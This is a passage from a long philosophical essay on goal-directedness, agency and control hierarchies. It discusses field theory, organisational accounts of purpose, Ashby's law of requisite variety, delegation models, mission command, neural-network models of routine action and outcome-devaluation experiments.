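They accept that this makes the word "agency" less complimentary than usual. A bacterium that stays outside the gradient has full agency but starves. They think organisms do best by giving up some self-direction and using what their surroundings offer, so more agency is not always better. They compare the bacterium to a person living outside any system of law, who has more agency than a citizen but isn't necessarily better off.

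This defence answers the complaint that aimless agency is worthless, but it doesn't show that the bacterium outside the gradient controls where it goes. Each tumble leaves the cell pointing in a largely random direction. By Babcock and McShea's own reasoning about dice, the cell causes its new direction without controlling it, just as someone who throws dice causes the numbers without controlling them. The cell does control its flagella, but it also controls them inside the gradient. Babcock and McShea treat control as a fixed quantity, so the cell must lose whatever the gradient gains. But if the gradient's influence replaces chance, the cell need not lose any control.

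### Purpose as self-maintenance

Another group of philosophers and biologists locates purpose in the way organisms maintain themselves. Their organisational account depends on the "closure of constraints". *Genealogies of organizational closure* defines constraints as things that act on processes while staying relatively unchanged. In an organism, these constraints also depend on one another. Blood vessels, for example, direct the flow of blood, and the flow nourishes the tissue of the vessels.

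In this circle, a part literally exists because of what it does. The heart, for example, exists now partly because it pumps. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* explains that a process belongs to the closed organisation if it helps to maintain the conditions it needs to exist. On this view, the organism's goal is to go on existing, and its other goals derive from that one. IAI's *Life, agency, and the evolution of free will* applies similar reasoning to a bacterium. Unlike a rock, a bacterium lasts only by staying active, so it has to get food.

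From this point of view, field theory explains how a bacterium finds food but not why finding food is its goal. Babcock and McShea list a moth circling a lamp, like the bacterium, as an example of guidance by a field. On an organisational account, however, the moth's circling would be a malfunction of some other behaviour, because it does nothing to keep the moth alive. Babcock and McShea suggest that Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, two leading organisational theorists, would probably also deny that a bacterium outside a gradient is acting as an agent. Its swimming machinery is running, but it isn't helping the cell to survive.

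McShea and Babcock reply that self-maintenance doesn't cover all goal-directed behaviour. An embryo is becoming something new, and so is a person learning a trade. They also think the organisational account neglects simple outside structures, such as gradients, and treats the environment mainly as a trigger. In their view, the bacterium relies on the gradient continually to find its way.

The reply about change is strong, and the organisational account has a related difficulty. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* notes that supporters of the account sometimes identify an organism's goal with existence in general and sometimes with the specific conditions of its existence. A change that keeps the organism viable is directed at its goal in the first sense, but in the second sense it may simply replace one goal with another. Pacific salmon are a further problem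 because they swim upriver to breed and then die. Some organisational theorists respond by extending closure across generations, so that breeding maintains an organisation that outlasts the individual.

Terrence Deacon and Miguel García-Valdecasas, whom Babcock and McShea name among their critics, take a position close to the organisational one. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (2023) starts from the fact that self-organising processes tend to bring themselves to a stop. A hurricane, for instance, uses up the temperature differences that drive it. Deacon and García-Valdecasas propose that purpose begins when two such processes are linked so that each limits the other and provides conditions the other needs. In Deacon's model, a set of chemical reactions produces molecules that assemble into a shell, which keeps the reacting chemicals from drifting apart. If the shell breaks,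 the reactions start again and can rebuild it.

On this view, being drawn to an end state is not enough for purpose. The rock and the hurricane do not qualify as purposeful because neither process preserves the conditions for its own continuation. Babcock and McShea reply to their critics that field theory does place agency inside the organism, and that fields are external only to the parts they guide. This answers the charge that they have moved all purpose into the environment, but it does not resolve the main disagreement, since a field can guide something to an end whether or not reaching that end preserves anything.

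The two accounts partly answer different questions, since field theory describes how an entity stays on course and self-maintenance offers a reason for counting one outcome as the goal. A bacterium could have both a gradient that lets it find food and an organisation that makes food matter to it. The accounts conflict directly over the hurricane, to which Babcock and McShea attribute some agency.

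### Does a gradient control the bacterium?

Skinner's definition of control doesn't distinguish between directing something and informing it. A gradient controls a bacterium in his sense, because changes in the gradient reliably change how the cell swims. The weather controls a barometer in the same sense, and a train timetable controls the people who read it.

Feedback control does distinguish them. A gradient affects what the bacterium senses, but the cell's own chemistry makes its runs longer when the concentration rises. If an engineer reversed that response, the same gradient would send the cell away from food. Babcock and McShea agree that nobody can predict from a field alone whether an entity inside it will behave in a goal-directed way. They are right that the cell also needs the gradient to find food, but needing information from the gradient doesn't mean the cell gets its goal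 from it.

Some of their other fields move things without giving them information. A rip current carries a swimmer out whether or not she notices it, and gravity pulls down a rock that has no senses. Starlight, by contrast, could guide the beetles only through their eyes, so the capped beetles lost their way even though the light still fell around them.

A gradient of drifting food also fails the test for being a higher level in a control hierarchy, because it changes the input the bacterium receives, not how the bacterium responds to a given input. A hormone that makes an animal respond differently to the same touch passes, and so does a want that makes someone notice post offices. Chemical gradients in an embryo can pass too, when they change how a cell will respond to later signals. The fields that best fit field theory's claim to explain control are therefore mostly inside organisms,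 where Babcock and McShea locate agency.

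## When it is better to set options than to command

A higher level has good reason to leave a choice open when the lower level has relevant information that the higher level lacks. For example, hormones prepare a female rat to mate, but the male's touch determines the timing. The hormones couldn't usefully fix the moment in advance, because nothing in her blood indicates when a male will arrive. How much the higher level should leave open also depends on how fast conditions change, how competent the lower level is, and how much the two levels' aims differ.

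### A response for every disturbance

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) uses a game to work out what a controller needs in order to cope with disturbances. One player picks a row of a table of letters. The second player sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet, and the second player wants it to be *a*.

| | Column α | Column β | Column γ |
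|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | b | a | c |
| Row 2 | a | c | b |
| Row 3 | c | b | a |

The second player can always get an *a* by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. Under a standing command to play β, that player would get an *a* only in row 1.

No letter appears twice in any column of this table. In every table like this, an outcome can cover at most one row per column, so a player with three columns can get the same outcome from at most three rows. Against nine rows, at least three different outcomes will occur. If V_D is the variety of the disturbances, V_R the variety of the responses and V_O the variety of the outcomes, all on a logarithmic scale, then

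V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. The law also implies that a controller is limited by its channels of communication, because information about the disturbance has to reach the controller before it can affect the response.

One of Ashby's exercises has a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter, which makes 576,000 bits in total. He can dictate 360,000 bits of orders a day, less than 4% of the enemy's ten million. Ten subordinates who could each issue as many orders would together reach 36%, so they too would have to leave most of the detail to the people below them.

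The law doesn't by itself make options better than commands. A general with enough signallers could command every response, just as the top level in the walk of twenty moves could command every try. But Ashby also describes an arrangement that needs less signalling. As with reference values, a controller chooses the target and a separate regulator deals with the disturbances. In the game, the controller would send only the target letter and let the player choose the column.

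Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that the law is "a limited tautology" and that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss other options. Ashby had already accepted that the law is a theorem about tables and does not depend on experiment. It applies to a real case when a single response would give a different outcome for each disturbance. It does not apply to a tortoise's shell, which turns many different blows into the same harmless outcome. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online encyclopedia entry, notes that a bacterium searching for food manages with only two actions.

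Ashby allowed for such cases. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by log k. A fixed command can therefore be good enough where different disturbances lead to the same outcome, as they do for the walker with a wall at its destination.

### Fast changes within parts, slow changes between them

Simon's work on hierarchies helps explain which details a higher level can ignore. He imagined a building with perfectly insulating outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles let heat through easily. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and the other rooms affect it in the long run only through their average temperatures.

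Suppose temperature differences halve every hour within a room and every two days between rooms. After six hours, differences between cubicles in the same room have fallen to less than 2% of their original size, while those between rooms are still at about 92%. One thermometer per room then gives a controller for the whole building nearly all the temperature information it needs. If that controller takes a reading once a day, it will miss most draughts in single cubicles, so only a local controller could correct them in time.

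Simon thought that organisations are usually nearly decomposable too, because people deal mostly with others in their own department. Local freedom has greater drawbacks when the parts affect one another strongly. Suppose two crews dig a tunnel from opposite ends, and each can pass a hard seam of rock on the left or the right. For each crew, the two sides are equally likely to be the easier one, and choosing the easier side saves £1 million. If the crews choose different sides, the two halves of the tunnel don't meet, and joining them costs extra.

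If each crew chooses for itself, they save a total of £2 million but pay the joining cost half the time. If the head engineer orders both to go left, they save £1 million on average and never pay the joining cost. The order is therefore better if joining the halves costs more than £2 million. The crews would do better still if they told each other which side suited them. They could then both take the side that suits both, or either side if they disagree, and save £1.5 million on average. So some of the advantage of a command here comes from the crews' inability to talk to each other.

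### What freedom costs when aims differ

The crews wanted the same thing as the engineer, but economists who study delegation usually assume that the lower level has somewhat different aims. Many start from a model that Bengt Holmström published in 1984.

Suppose the owner of a chain of shops has to decide what share of one branch's budget should go to advertising. The right share, s, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the branch manager knows it. But the manager likes advertising and would rather spend s + b, even if this exceeds the budget. The owner's loss is the square of the difference between the share spent and the right share.

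If the owner commands a single share, the best choice is 0.5, with an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the manager is free to choose, the share is always too high by b, so the loss is b². The owner can also permit any share up to a cap, c. As long as c is at least b and at most 1, the expected loss is

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The first term covers the cases where the manager can spend the preferred share, and the second covers those where the cap prevents it. For b up to 0.5, the loss is smallest when c = 1 − b, where it equals b² − (4/3)b³. With this cap, the manager spends 1 − b whenever s is above 1 − 2b. The average value of s in those cases is also 1 − b, so the cap is the best single command for those cases.

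| Manager's bias, b | Loss with a command of 0.5 | Loss with full freedom | Loss with a cap of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, full freedom and capped freedom are both far better than the command, and the cap adds little. With a bias of 0.3, full freedom is slightly worse than the command, but capped freedom is clearly better than both. With a bias of 0.5, the manager always wants to spend at least 0.5, so a cap of 0.5 has the same effect as commanding that share. The owner never needs to set a minimum, because this manager never wants to spend too little.

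### The assumptions behind the cap

The best set of options depends on which values of s are possible. Suppose the right share is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the manager's bias is 0.3. If the manager can choose any share, the expected loss is 0.09, and a cap of 1 reduces it to 0.045. If the owner permits only 0 and 1, the loss falls to zero, because 0.3 is closer to 0 than to 1 and the manager therefore chooses correctly every time.

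In *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, Melumad and Shibano (1991) studied a more general version, in which the decision-maker can't use payments to make the informed party choose well. They found that when the two parties disagree enough, the best rule the decision-maker can commit to is discontinuous, so a small change in circumstances can make the decision jump past the choices in between.

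The owner's ability to commit matters because the owner can infer the right share from the manager's choice. If the owner knows that the bias is 0.1 and the manager asks to spend 0.6, the owner can work out that the right share is 0.5 and may be tempted to cut the spending. A manager who expects this will ask for more, and the owner will no longer be able to rely on the request to infer the right share.

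An owner who can commit doesn't need to delegate. The owner could ask the manager what the right share is and promise to command that share plus b, up to the cap. The manager would have no reason to lie, and spending would be the same as under delegation. This is an example of the revelation principle, which is roughly that a decision-maker can match the result of any arrangement by asking for reports under rules that make honesty worthwhile. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, point out that where the principle applies, delegation can do no better than central decision-making.

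The advantage of delegation must therefore come from something the principle leaves out. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein study contracts that can cover only a limited number of contingencies. Suppose the manager has no bias, but the owner's rules can distinguish only four ranges of s. The best command for each range still leaves an expected loss of about 0.005, whereas letting the manager choose freely would leave none.

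The example also assumes that the manager already knows the right share. Deimen and Szalay (2018), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, consider an expert who must first choose what to learn. If the expert has the power to decide, they learn which action is best for themselves and take it. If the decision-maker keeps that power and asks for advice, the expert may have reason to gather information that is equally useful to both. Giving the lower level freedom because of what it knows can therefore make what it learns less useful to the higher level.

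### Delay and poor judgement

The advertising example can also include delay and error. Suppose the owner learns the right share from reports, but by the time a command takes effect, the right share has drifted at random by an amount with a standard deviation of d. The expected loss from commanding is then d². Suppose also that the manager misjudges the right share at random, with a standard deviation of σ, and makes no allowance for this. Ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, full freedom is better than commanding when

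b² + σ² < d²

If the bias and the error are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.02. If the drift has a standard deviation of 0.05 after one hour and the changes in different hours are independent, d² grows by 0.0025 an hour and reaches 0.02 after eight hours. The owner should therefore command if reports and orders get through in less than eight hours, and otherwise leave the choice to the manager.

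If the manager has no bias but an error of 0.3, the loss is 0.09. The owner would do better to command 0.5 without any reports.

A lower level can be biased without being selfish. The reinforcement learning worker that took the nearest door was pursuing exactly the subgoal it was given, but its route was still too long. The rule also assumes that the owner knows b. An owner who underestimates the manager's bias will allow too much freedom, while one who overestimates it will leave some of the manager's knowledge unused.

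### Bennett's theorem

Bennett (2024) argues in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* that a system can adapt well at its higher levels only if its lower levels leave enough options open. He describes a system as a stack of layers, such as cells, organs and an organism. Each layer has a vocabulary of facts that it can fix. A policy fixes some of these facts, and its "weakness" is the number of consistent ways to complete it by fixing more of them or none.

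Suppose the lower layer has three independent switches, and its vocabulary consists of "switch 1 is on", "switch 2 is on" and "switch 3 is on". A policy that fixes only switch 1 has four completions, because it can add either of the other switches, both or neither. Each completion becomes one term in the vocabulary of the layer above, so the higher layer can form at most 2⁴, or 16, statements. If the lower policy fixes all three switches, it has one completion, and the higher layer can form at most two statements. If it fixes none, it has eight completions, and the limit is 2⁸, or 256.

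Bennett's theorem turns this count into a limit on adaptability:

ε + |O| ≤ 2^|Ext(π)|

Here |Ext(π)| is the number of completions of the lower policy π, and |O| is the number of correct outputs at the higher layer. Bennett measures adaptability by ε, the largest number of completions beyond the correct outputs that any correct higher policy leaves open.

The theorem sets only an upper limit, so weakening the lower policy doesn't guarantee that the higher layer will adapt better. Bennett says that any increase in ε requires a weaker policy below, but the inequality implies this only if the higher layer has already reached the limit. A lower policy with 20 completions allows more than a million statements above it. If ε + |O| is only 100, the lower layer could lose 13 of those completions without the limit becoming a problem.

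The theorem only counts completions, so it does not distinguish useful latitude from noise. It supports leaving latitude at lower levels, but showing that those levels must themselves adapt needs further argument. Bennett's examples include a swarm of drones that falls apart when it loses its leader but could survive if each drone coordinated with its neighbours. He describes these examples as thought experiments, not empirical proof.

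### Over-constrained groups and cancer

In Bennett's model, constraints from above that are too tight can also stop the parts of a system from acting together, because the parts need at least one policy that is acceptable to all of them. Suppose three departments need a day to meet. The first can manage Monday or Tuesday, the second Tuesday or Wednesday, and the third Tuesday or Thursday. They can all meet on Tuesday, until head office forbids the first department to hold meetings that day. Now no day suits all three, although the second and third can still meet on Tuesday without the first.

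Bennett calls a subset that can still act together a "splinter" and compares this situation, "purely by analogy", to cancer. On some accounts, cancer begins when cells lose the signals that connect them to the rest of the body and start to pursue their own lower-level goals.

He proves only that if no policy suits every part, any policy the system follows will fail to suit at least one. It doesn't follow that this part will compete with the others or multiply at their expense. The biological account may even suggest the opposite, since cells that have lost contact with the body seem to have too little guidance from above.

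Loosening the constraints doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Even if head office allows meetings on Tuesday, the departments could still choose different days. Bennett accepts that constraints can be too loose and recommends the weakest ones that still achieve the purpose.

### Mission command

Armies have tried to apply a similar principle through mission command, in which commanders state the purpose and limits of an operation and leave the method to their subordinates. Bennett cites it as an example of delegation shortening feedback loops, because the units closest to events can depart from detailed orders to serve the higher commander's intent.

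For example, an order might tell an officer to hold a bridge until Friday to stop the enemy from crossing the river, and not to shell the nearby town. If the enemy heads for a ford upstream, an officer who knows the purpose can move troops there. An officer told only to hold the bridge would have to ask for new instructions or stay put while the enemy crossed elsewhere.

The doctrine has its roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The US Army's 2019 manual lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. In terms of the advertising example, competence reduces σ, while shared understanding and a clear statement of intent should reduce b. The manual advises closer control when a team is new or the rules for using force are restrictive, and looser control when the situation is unpredictable.

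The evidence that mission command works is mostly historical and hard to interpret. Nobody can rerun a campaign with a different style of command, and an army that gives junior officers such freedom also has to train them well, so its victories may be due as much to training as to the style of command. Adopting the doctrine on paper may also change little. Eitan Shamir, whose work Bennett cites, has argued that the US Army's managerial approach to command made the doctrine hard to put into practice.

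Even the Prussian record is mixed. At Spicheren in August 1870, a Prussian division commander attacked the French on his own initiative, without orders from the high command, and met a stronger force than he expected. Other officers, also acting on their own initiative, marched their units towards the gunfire, rescued the division and helped to win the battle. But the attack disrupted the high command's plan to trap a larger French force, and the Germans lost more men than the French did.

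Tight control is most clearly justified when units strongly affect one another or a single mistake could be disastrous. Artillery that fires just ahead of advancing infantry must follow a fixed timetable, because a gunner who improvises may hit his own side. Governments reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for top leaders for similar reasons.

The people at the scene may also lack the most important information. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts, its captain thought war might have begun and wanted to prepare the torpedo, but other officers dissuaded him. Commanders in Moscow knew far less than the crew about the explosions around the submarine, but they knew whether there was a war.

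Bennett's historical example is Nordbat 2, a battalion of mostly Swedish UN peacekeepers who went to Bosnia in 1993. Its officers came from an army that practised mission command, and they saw protecting civilians as the purpose of their mission. To protect them, they returned fire more readily than other peacekeepers and sometimes disregarded orders from the UN and their own government. They used their freedom well by their own understanding of the mission, but the superiors whose orders they ignored saw them as subordinates with their own aims.

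## Whether the goal must be represented, and which level has it

The officers of Nordbat 2 could explain what they were trying to achieve, so their superiors could compare the battalion's aims with their own. Most levels of a control hierarchy can't provide such an explanation, so we need a criterion for whether a level has a goal. Having a goal might require a description of the outcome stored inside the system, or only behaviour that reliably reaches the outcome.

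### A network that makes coffee

Psychologists have argued about this by studying how people make hot drinks. On the traditional account, the mind contains a schema, or stored outline, for each task and subtask. The schema for making coffee activates the one for adding sugar, which activates simpler ones such as picking up a spoon. In Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice's 2000 model, goals connect the levels.

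Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, trained a neural network with no separate units for schemas or goals. At each step, the network received the features of the object it was looking at and the object it was holding, and selected one action, such as "pour" or "look at the spoon". The 50 units between input and output also received their own activity from the previous step, so the network could carry information forward.

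The network learned a 37-step coffee task and a 20-step tea task from examples. The coffee task had four versions, because the sugar could come before or after the cream, and from a packet or a bowl. An instruction to make coffee or tea appeared at the first step or not at all. After training, the network made no errors in 300 test runs.

Adding sugar from a packet takes the same actions in both tasks, and the objects look the same, but afterwards only coffee may need cream. The network continued each task correctly because a small shift in the activity of its 50 units recorded which drink it was making. Apart from that shift, the activity followed almost the same path while the network added sugar to either drink.

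This arrangement also handles a case that is difficult for schemas. A waiter has three regular customers: one takes no sugar, one takes one spoonful and one takes two. A single schema for adding sugar can't vary with the customer, while separate schemas would duplicate most of each other's steps. Botvinick and Plaut's network learned all three versions and used similar activity for the steps they shared.

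### Slips and brain damage

Botvinick and Plaut then added random noise to the 50 units after each step. With a little noise, the network made mistakes like those of absent-minded people. Most errors came where one subtask ended and another began, and usually the network performed a complete subtask in the wrong place, such as adding sugar a second time. In the tea task, the most common mistake was to add cream. The odds of this were 0.02 if tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, and 0.15 if coffee had been five times as common as tea.

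The network's records of "sugar added" and "sugar not yet added" were most alike halfway through the next subtask, so the model also predicted that a distraction then would cause more errors than one near the end, even though the errors appear only when the subtask is over. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) confirmed this in people who were interrupted while repeatedly making coffee.

With more noise, the network's behaviour became disorganised in much the same way as that of some people with brain damage. The share of actions that belonged to no completed subtask rose from 1% to 58%. For one patient, it was about half a month after his problems began. But at one fairly high level of noise, 77% of the network's errors were omissions, whereas studies of patients usually find 30 to 40%. In the worst-affected patients, though, omissions are a large majority.

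These results are good evidence that a system can produce hierarchically structured behaviour without containing a matching hierarchy of parts. They are weaker evidence that such a system needs no goals. In one noisy run, the network opened the sugar bowl, picked up the spoon and stirred the coffee without adding any sugar. It then added the cream and drank the coffee. After an error it tended to fall back into a familiar sequence, so it persisted in following the routine rather than in trying to make sweet coffee.

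### Stirring without a spoon

Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, replied that people need goals to substitute one means for another. Suppose someone has no clean spoon and stirs their coffee with the handle of a fork. If "mix in the sugar" is a goal, anything that achieves it can replace the spoon. A system that has learned only which action follows which in each situation may have no basis for treating the fork as a replacement.

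The coffee network could add sugar from a packet or a bowl, but it had been trained on examples of both. The simulated packets were never empty, so the tests didn't show whether it would use the bowl if the packet failed. Learning from complete sequences could also require many examples. If a task has four subtasks and each can be done in three ways, there are 81 (3⁴) possible sequences but only 12 subtask methods. A system organised by goals can learn those 12 methods separately. A network might also learn to recombine them, but that has to be demonstrated.

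In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006), Botvinick and Plaut answered that their critics had mistaken superficial matters of implementation for fundamental theoretical ones. Their answer has some merit, because a designer could give the same kind of network a description of the desired outcome as an extra input and train it on many outcomes, and it might then find substitutes. But such a network would represent goals, so the answer would defend this type of network without showing that goals play no part in behaviour.

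Schema theories have a gap too. Botvinick and Plaut had pointed out that Cooper and Shallice's earlier model stipulated that a higher unit stays active until its subgoals are achieved, but included no mechanism for checking whether they had been. Hommel (2021) makes a similar complaint in *GOALIATH*, that many models treat goals as switches that somehow "know" when to turn a task on. Models that use goals in this way describe flexible behaviour but do not explain it.

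Later work mostly favours a mixture. The thesis *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people adapted routine procedures to changed circumstances quite readily. Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal (2013), in *The Goal Circuit Model*, combine intentional control with actions triggered by the surroundings, and propose that learning gradually reduces the need for intentional control. That fits the evidence that practised actions can merge into a single chunk. A person may need the goal while learning to make coffee, do without it on most mornings, and need it again when circumstances change, such as when the spoons are dirty.

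A network also does not need a programmer to give it goals, since the sequence models of Kobayashi and colleagues learned to represent subgoals that nobody had labelled.

### Making the reward worthless

When psychologists contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit, they use a stricter standard than persistence and plasticity. In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson divided this standard into two criteria, which Hommel calls the belief criterion (knowing what an action leads to) and the desire criterion (wanting that outcome). Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, add that the animal must use an internal representation of the outcome to select and regulate its actions.

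The standard test is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then gives it the same food away from the lever, followed by a drug that makes it sick. When the rat returns to the lever, it should press less if it was pressing to get the food, but carry on as before if the sight of the lever simply elicits pressing.

To see why the test works, suppose that each press produces a pellet half the time and that a pellet is worth 10 to the rat. A goal-directed rat stores these two facts separately and multiplies them, so a press is worth 5. When sickness changes the pellet's value to −10, the value of a press immediately becomes −5. A rat with a habit stores only the 5, as a score for pressing, and being sick somewhere else doesn't change that score.

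The experimenter also has to stop the lever from producing pellets during the test, because the habitual rat would learn from them. If each press moved its score a tenth of the way towards the new average of −5, the score would be below zero after seven presses, and the habitual rat would stop as well. Without pellets, any early difference between the rats has to come from what they already know.

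In 1981 Christopher Adams and Dickinson found that rats pressed a lever for food less after the food had made them ill. In 1982 Adams reported that this depended on how much training the rats had received. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less, but those that had earned 500 kept pressing. The movement was the same in both cases, so we can't tell which kind of control produced it just by watching a rat press a lever.

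A rat might also press less because it feels unwell or has become afraid of the cage. Experimenters can rule this out by training it to perform two actions for two different foods, then devaluing only one food. If the rat gives up only the action that produced that food, neither fear nor a general loss of appetite can explain the change. To test separately whether the rat knows that pressing produces food, they can start giving it free pellets, so that food arrives as often when it doesn't press as when it does. A rat that knows what pressing achieves should then press less, even though it still likes the food.

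If the rat passes, something in it combines knowledge of the action with the value of the food, but the tests don't show where this happens. The spinal circuits that move the paw presumably contain neither.

### The digger wasp

For decades, the digger wasp was the best-known example of an animal whose behaviour looks purposeful but isn't. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the nest, comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and then inspects the nest again. In the usual version of the story, someone did this forty times and the wasp never learned to skip the inspection.

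The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published the observation in 1879. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made it famous about a century later as an example of a mindless mechanism that had seemed intelligent. In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story back to the original observations and found that they had never been as clear as the story suggested. Fabre described another colony in which the wasps broke out of the loop after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Later experiments also gave mixed results. Keijzer criticised cognitive scientists for continuing to repeat the anecdote without consulting this evidence.

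Even a wasp that did repeat herself forty times would be poor evidence for or against a represented goal. Each time she comes out and finds the cricket in the wrong place, she persists in bringing it back, but she doesn't use the fact that she has just inspected the nest. Readied behaviours with separate triggers would produce this loop, because a cricket at the entrance would trigger an inspection each time. A goal combined with a poor memory might produce it too. The loop may not even be a mistake, since the nest could have changed while she was fetching the cricket and another look takes her little effort.

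A better experiment would test what the wasp does when the inspection or the cricket is worthless. For example, the experimenter could fill the burrow with stones and see whether the wasp still leaves a cricket at the entrance.

### Where the goal is supposed to be

Philosophers and scientists would disagree about the wasp even if they knew all the facts about her behaviour, because they mean different things by "having a goal".

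On a behavioural view, persistence and plasticity are enough for a system to be goal-directed. In Ernest Nagel's version, described in Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised. Nagel preferred this to the biologist Ernst Mayr's proposal that an evolved programme must guide the process, partly because observers can't see the programme yet can reliably tell which processes have goals. Okasha replies that this confuses how people recognise a goal with what makes something a goal. For example, people recognised gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew about atomic numbers.

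The same reply weakens the behavioural view in general. Hommel cites a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers described the shapes as characters with motives. He also cites Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles. Suppose a vehicle has a light sensor on each side, and each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle swings left and speeds towards the lamp. If someone pushes it aside, it swings back. Its behaviour is persistent and plastic, but it contains only sensors, wires and motors, and none of them represents the goal of reaching the lamp.

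On a representational view, the vehicle has no goal, because having one requires an internal state that stands for the outcome and guides behaviour towards it. Hommel thinks that researchers have to find such states by experiment rather than assume them. Some experiments suggest that people have them. People start an action sooner if its effect will match it, for instance if pressing a left-hand key will turn on a light on the left. The light comes on only after the press, so the person must already have been expecting it while preparing to act.

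On this view, it is hard to decide what counts as a representation. A thermostat's setting of 20°C passes a lenient version of the test, because it is an internal state that stands for an outcome and guides the heating towards it. But the thermostat has no knowledge that burning gas warms the room and no way of valuing warmth, so it fails the criteria for belief and desire.

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do: from its physics, from what it was designed to do, or from the beliefs and goals it would be rational for it to have. He called the last the intentional stance. On his view, a thing has a goal if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well, and there is no further fact about whether the goal is really there. The stance is most useful when the other two methods are impractical. Few people could predict a chess program's next move from its code,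 but anyone who plays well can often predict it by assuming that the program wants to win.

This approach can assign different goals to different levels. For example, the reinforcement learning worker took the nearest door out of a room. We can predict this by assuming that its goal was to leave the room as quickly as possible. If we assumed that its goal was to reach the target outside, we would wrongly predict that it would take the far door. The goal of reaching the target belongs, at best, to the manager.

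Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, apply a similar view to cells and tissues. For them, a goal exists wherever tools such as control theory and behavioural science give good prediction and control. One sign of a goal is that a small intervention produces a large, organised result. They cite an experiment in which a 24-hour treatment led an animal to regrow a leg over a year and a half. The experimenters didn't have to direct each cell, so Levin and Resnik infer that the tissue did much of the problem-solving.

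To count as goal-directed, a process must correct itself when something gets in its way, so a brief trigger with an elaborate result is not enough. The fly's giant fibre neurons launch a complete escape with a very short signal, and a push on the first domino can topple ten thousand. Levin and Resnik also include persistence and plasticity in their definition of intelligence, and these are better evidence of goal-directedness than the ratio of effort to result.

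### Crediting a part with the goal of its whole

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, warn against finding goals at too many levels. They describe attributing a property to a part when it belongs only to the whole as a form of the "metonymic fallacy". For example, the heart helps keep an animal alive, but that doesn't mean the heart has that goal.

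They propose sorting the candidates by imagining each one moved elsewhere in its normal environment and asking whether it could still maintain itself and reproduce. A bacterium could, and so could most whole organisms and a honeybee colony, which beekeepers routinely move. A human gene could not, because it would need to be in the right position among the cell's copying machinery. Most organs and tissues also fail, since they survive a move only if someone reconnects them to a blood supply.

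Whether something is a candidate for having goals can depend on its surroundings. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places in the genome. Some carry instructions for the proteins they need, and these are candidates. Others rely on proteins made by their neighbours, so they are candidates only when the right neighbours are present.

Bourrat and Barron still allow people to talk as if a part had a goal when this is useful shorthand. For example, "the heart is for pumping blood" replaces a long physiological explanation. But the shorthand can mislead, as when biologists thought that worker bees exist to serve the queen and so overlooked how much the workers collectively control her.

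Their test suits the goals it was meant for, survival and reproduction, but it is too strict for a control hierarchy. A frog's spinal cord would die if someone moved it elsewhere in the body, yet it can direct the wiping reflex without the brain. The cord can be the level that gets acid off the skin even though it doesn't have the goal of keeping the frog alive.

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne go further in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, criticising biologists who treat agency as a capacity that mechanisms and natural selection can't explain. In their view, complex feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection and operate at several scales account for everything that people invoke agency to explain. They add that this idea of agency has produced no successful experimental programme of its own.

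Levin and Resnik dispute this last point. They accept that chemistry underlies every case, but argue that knowing the chemistry was not enough to reveal what the tissues could do, and that researchers made the discoveries by treating the tissues as if they pursued goals. This argument is hard to assess because nobody can rerun the research without that idea. DiFrisco and Gawne have a stronger case about explanation. If someone finds the feedback loop that regrows the leg, calling the tissue an agent adds no further cause. But the loop still has a target, which is useful to know.

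### Agents composed of agents

Firms, countries and perhaps minds seem to have goals that differ from those of their parts. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be an agent, doesn't yet have a good theory of this. Game theory usually describes interacting agents on a single level. Economic theories of organisation have two levels, but they tend to treat the employee as an agent and the firm as a set of contracts. Some researchers want a theory that uses the same kind of mathematical object at every level. Such a theory could describe both a firm that wants its employees to be more loyal and employees who want the firm to leave them alone.

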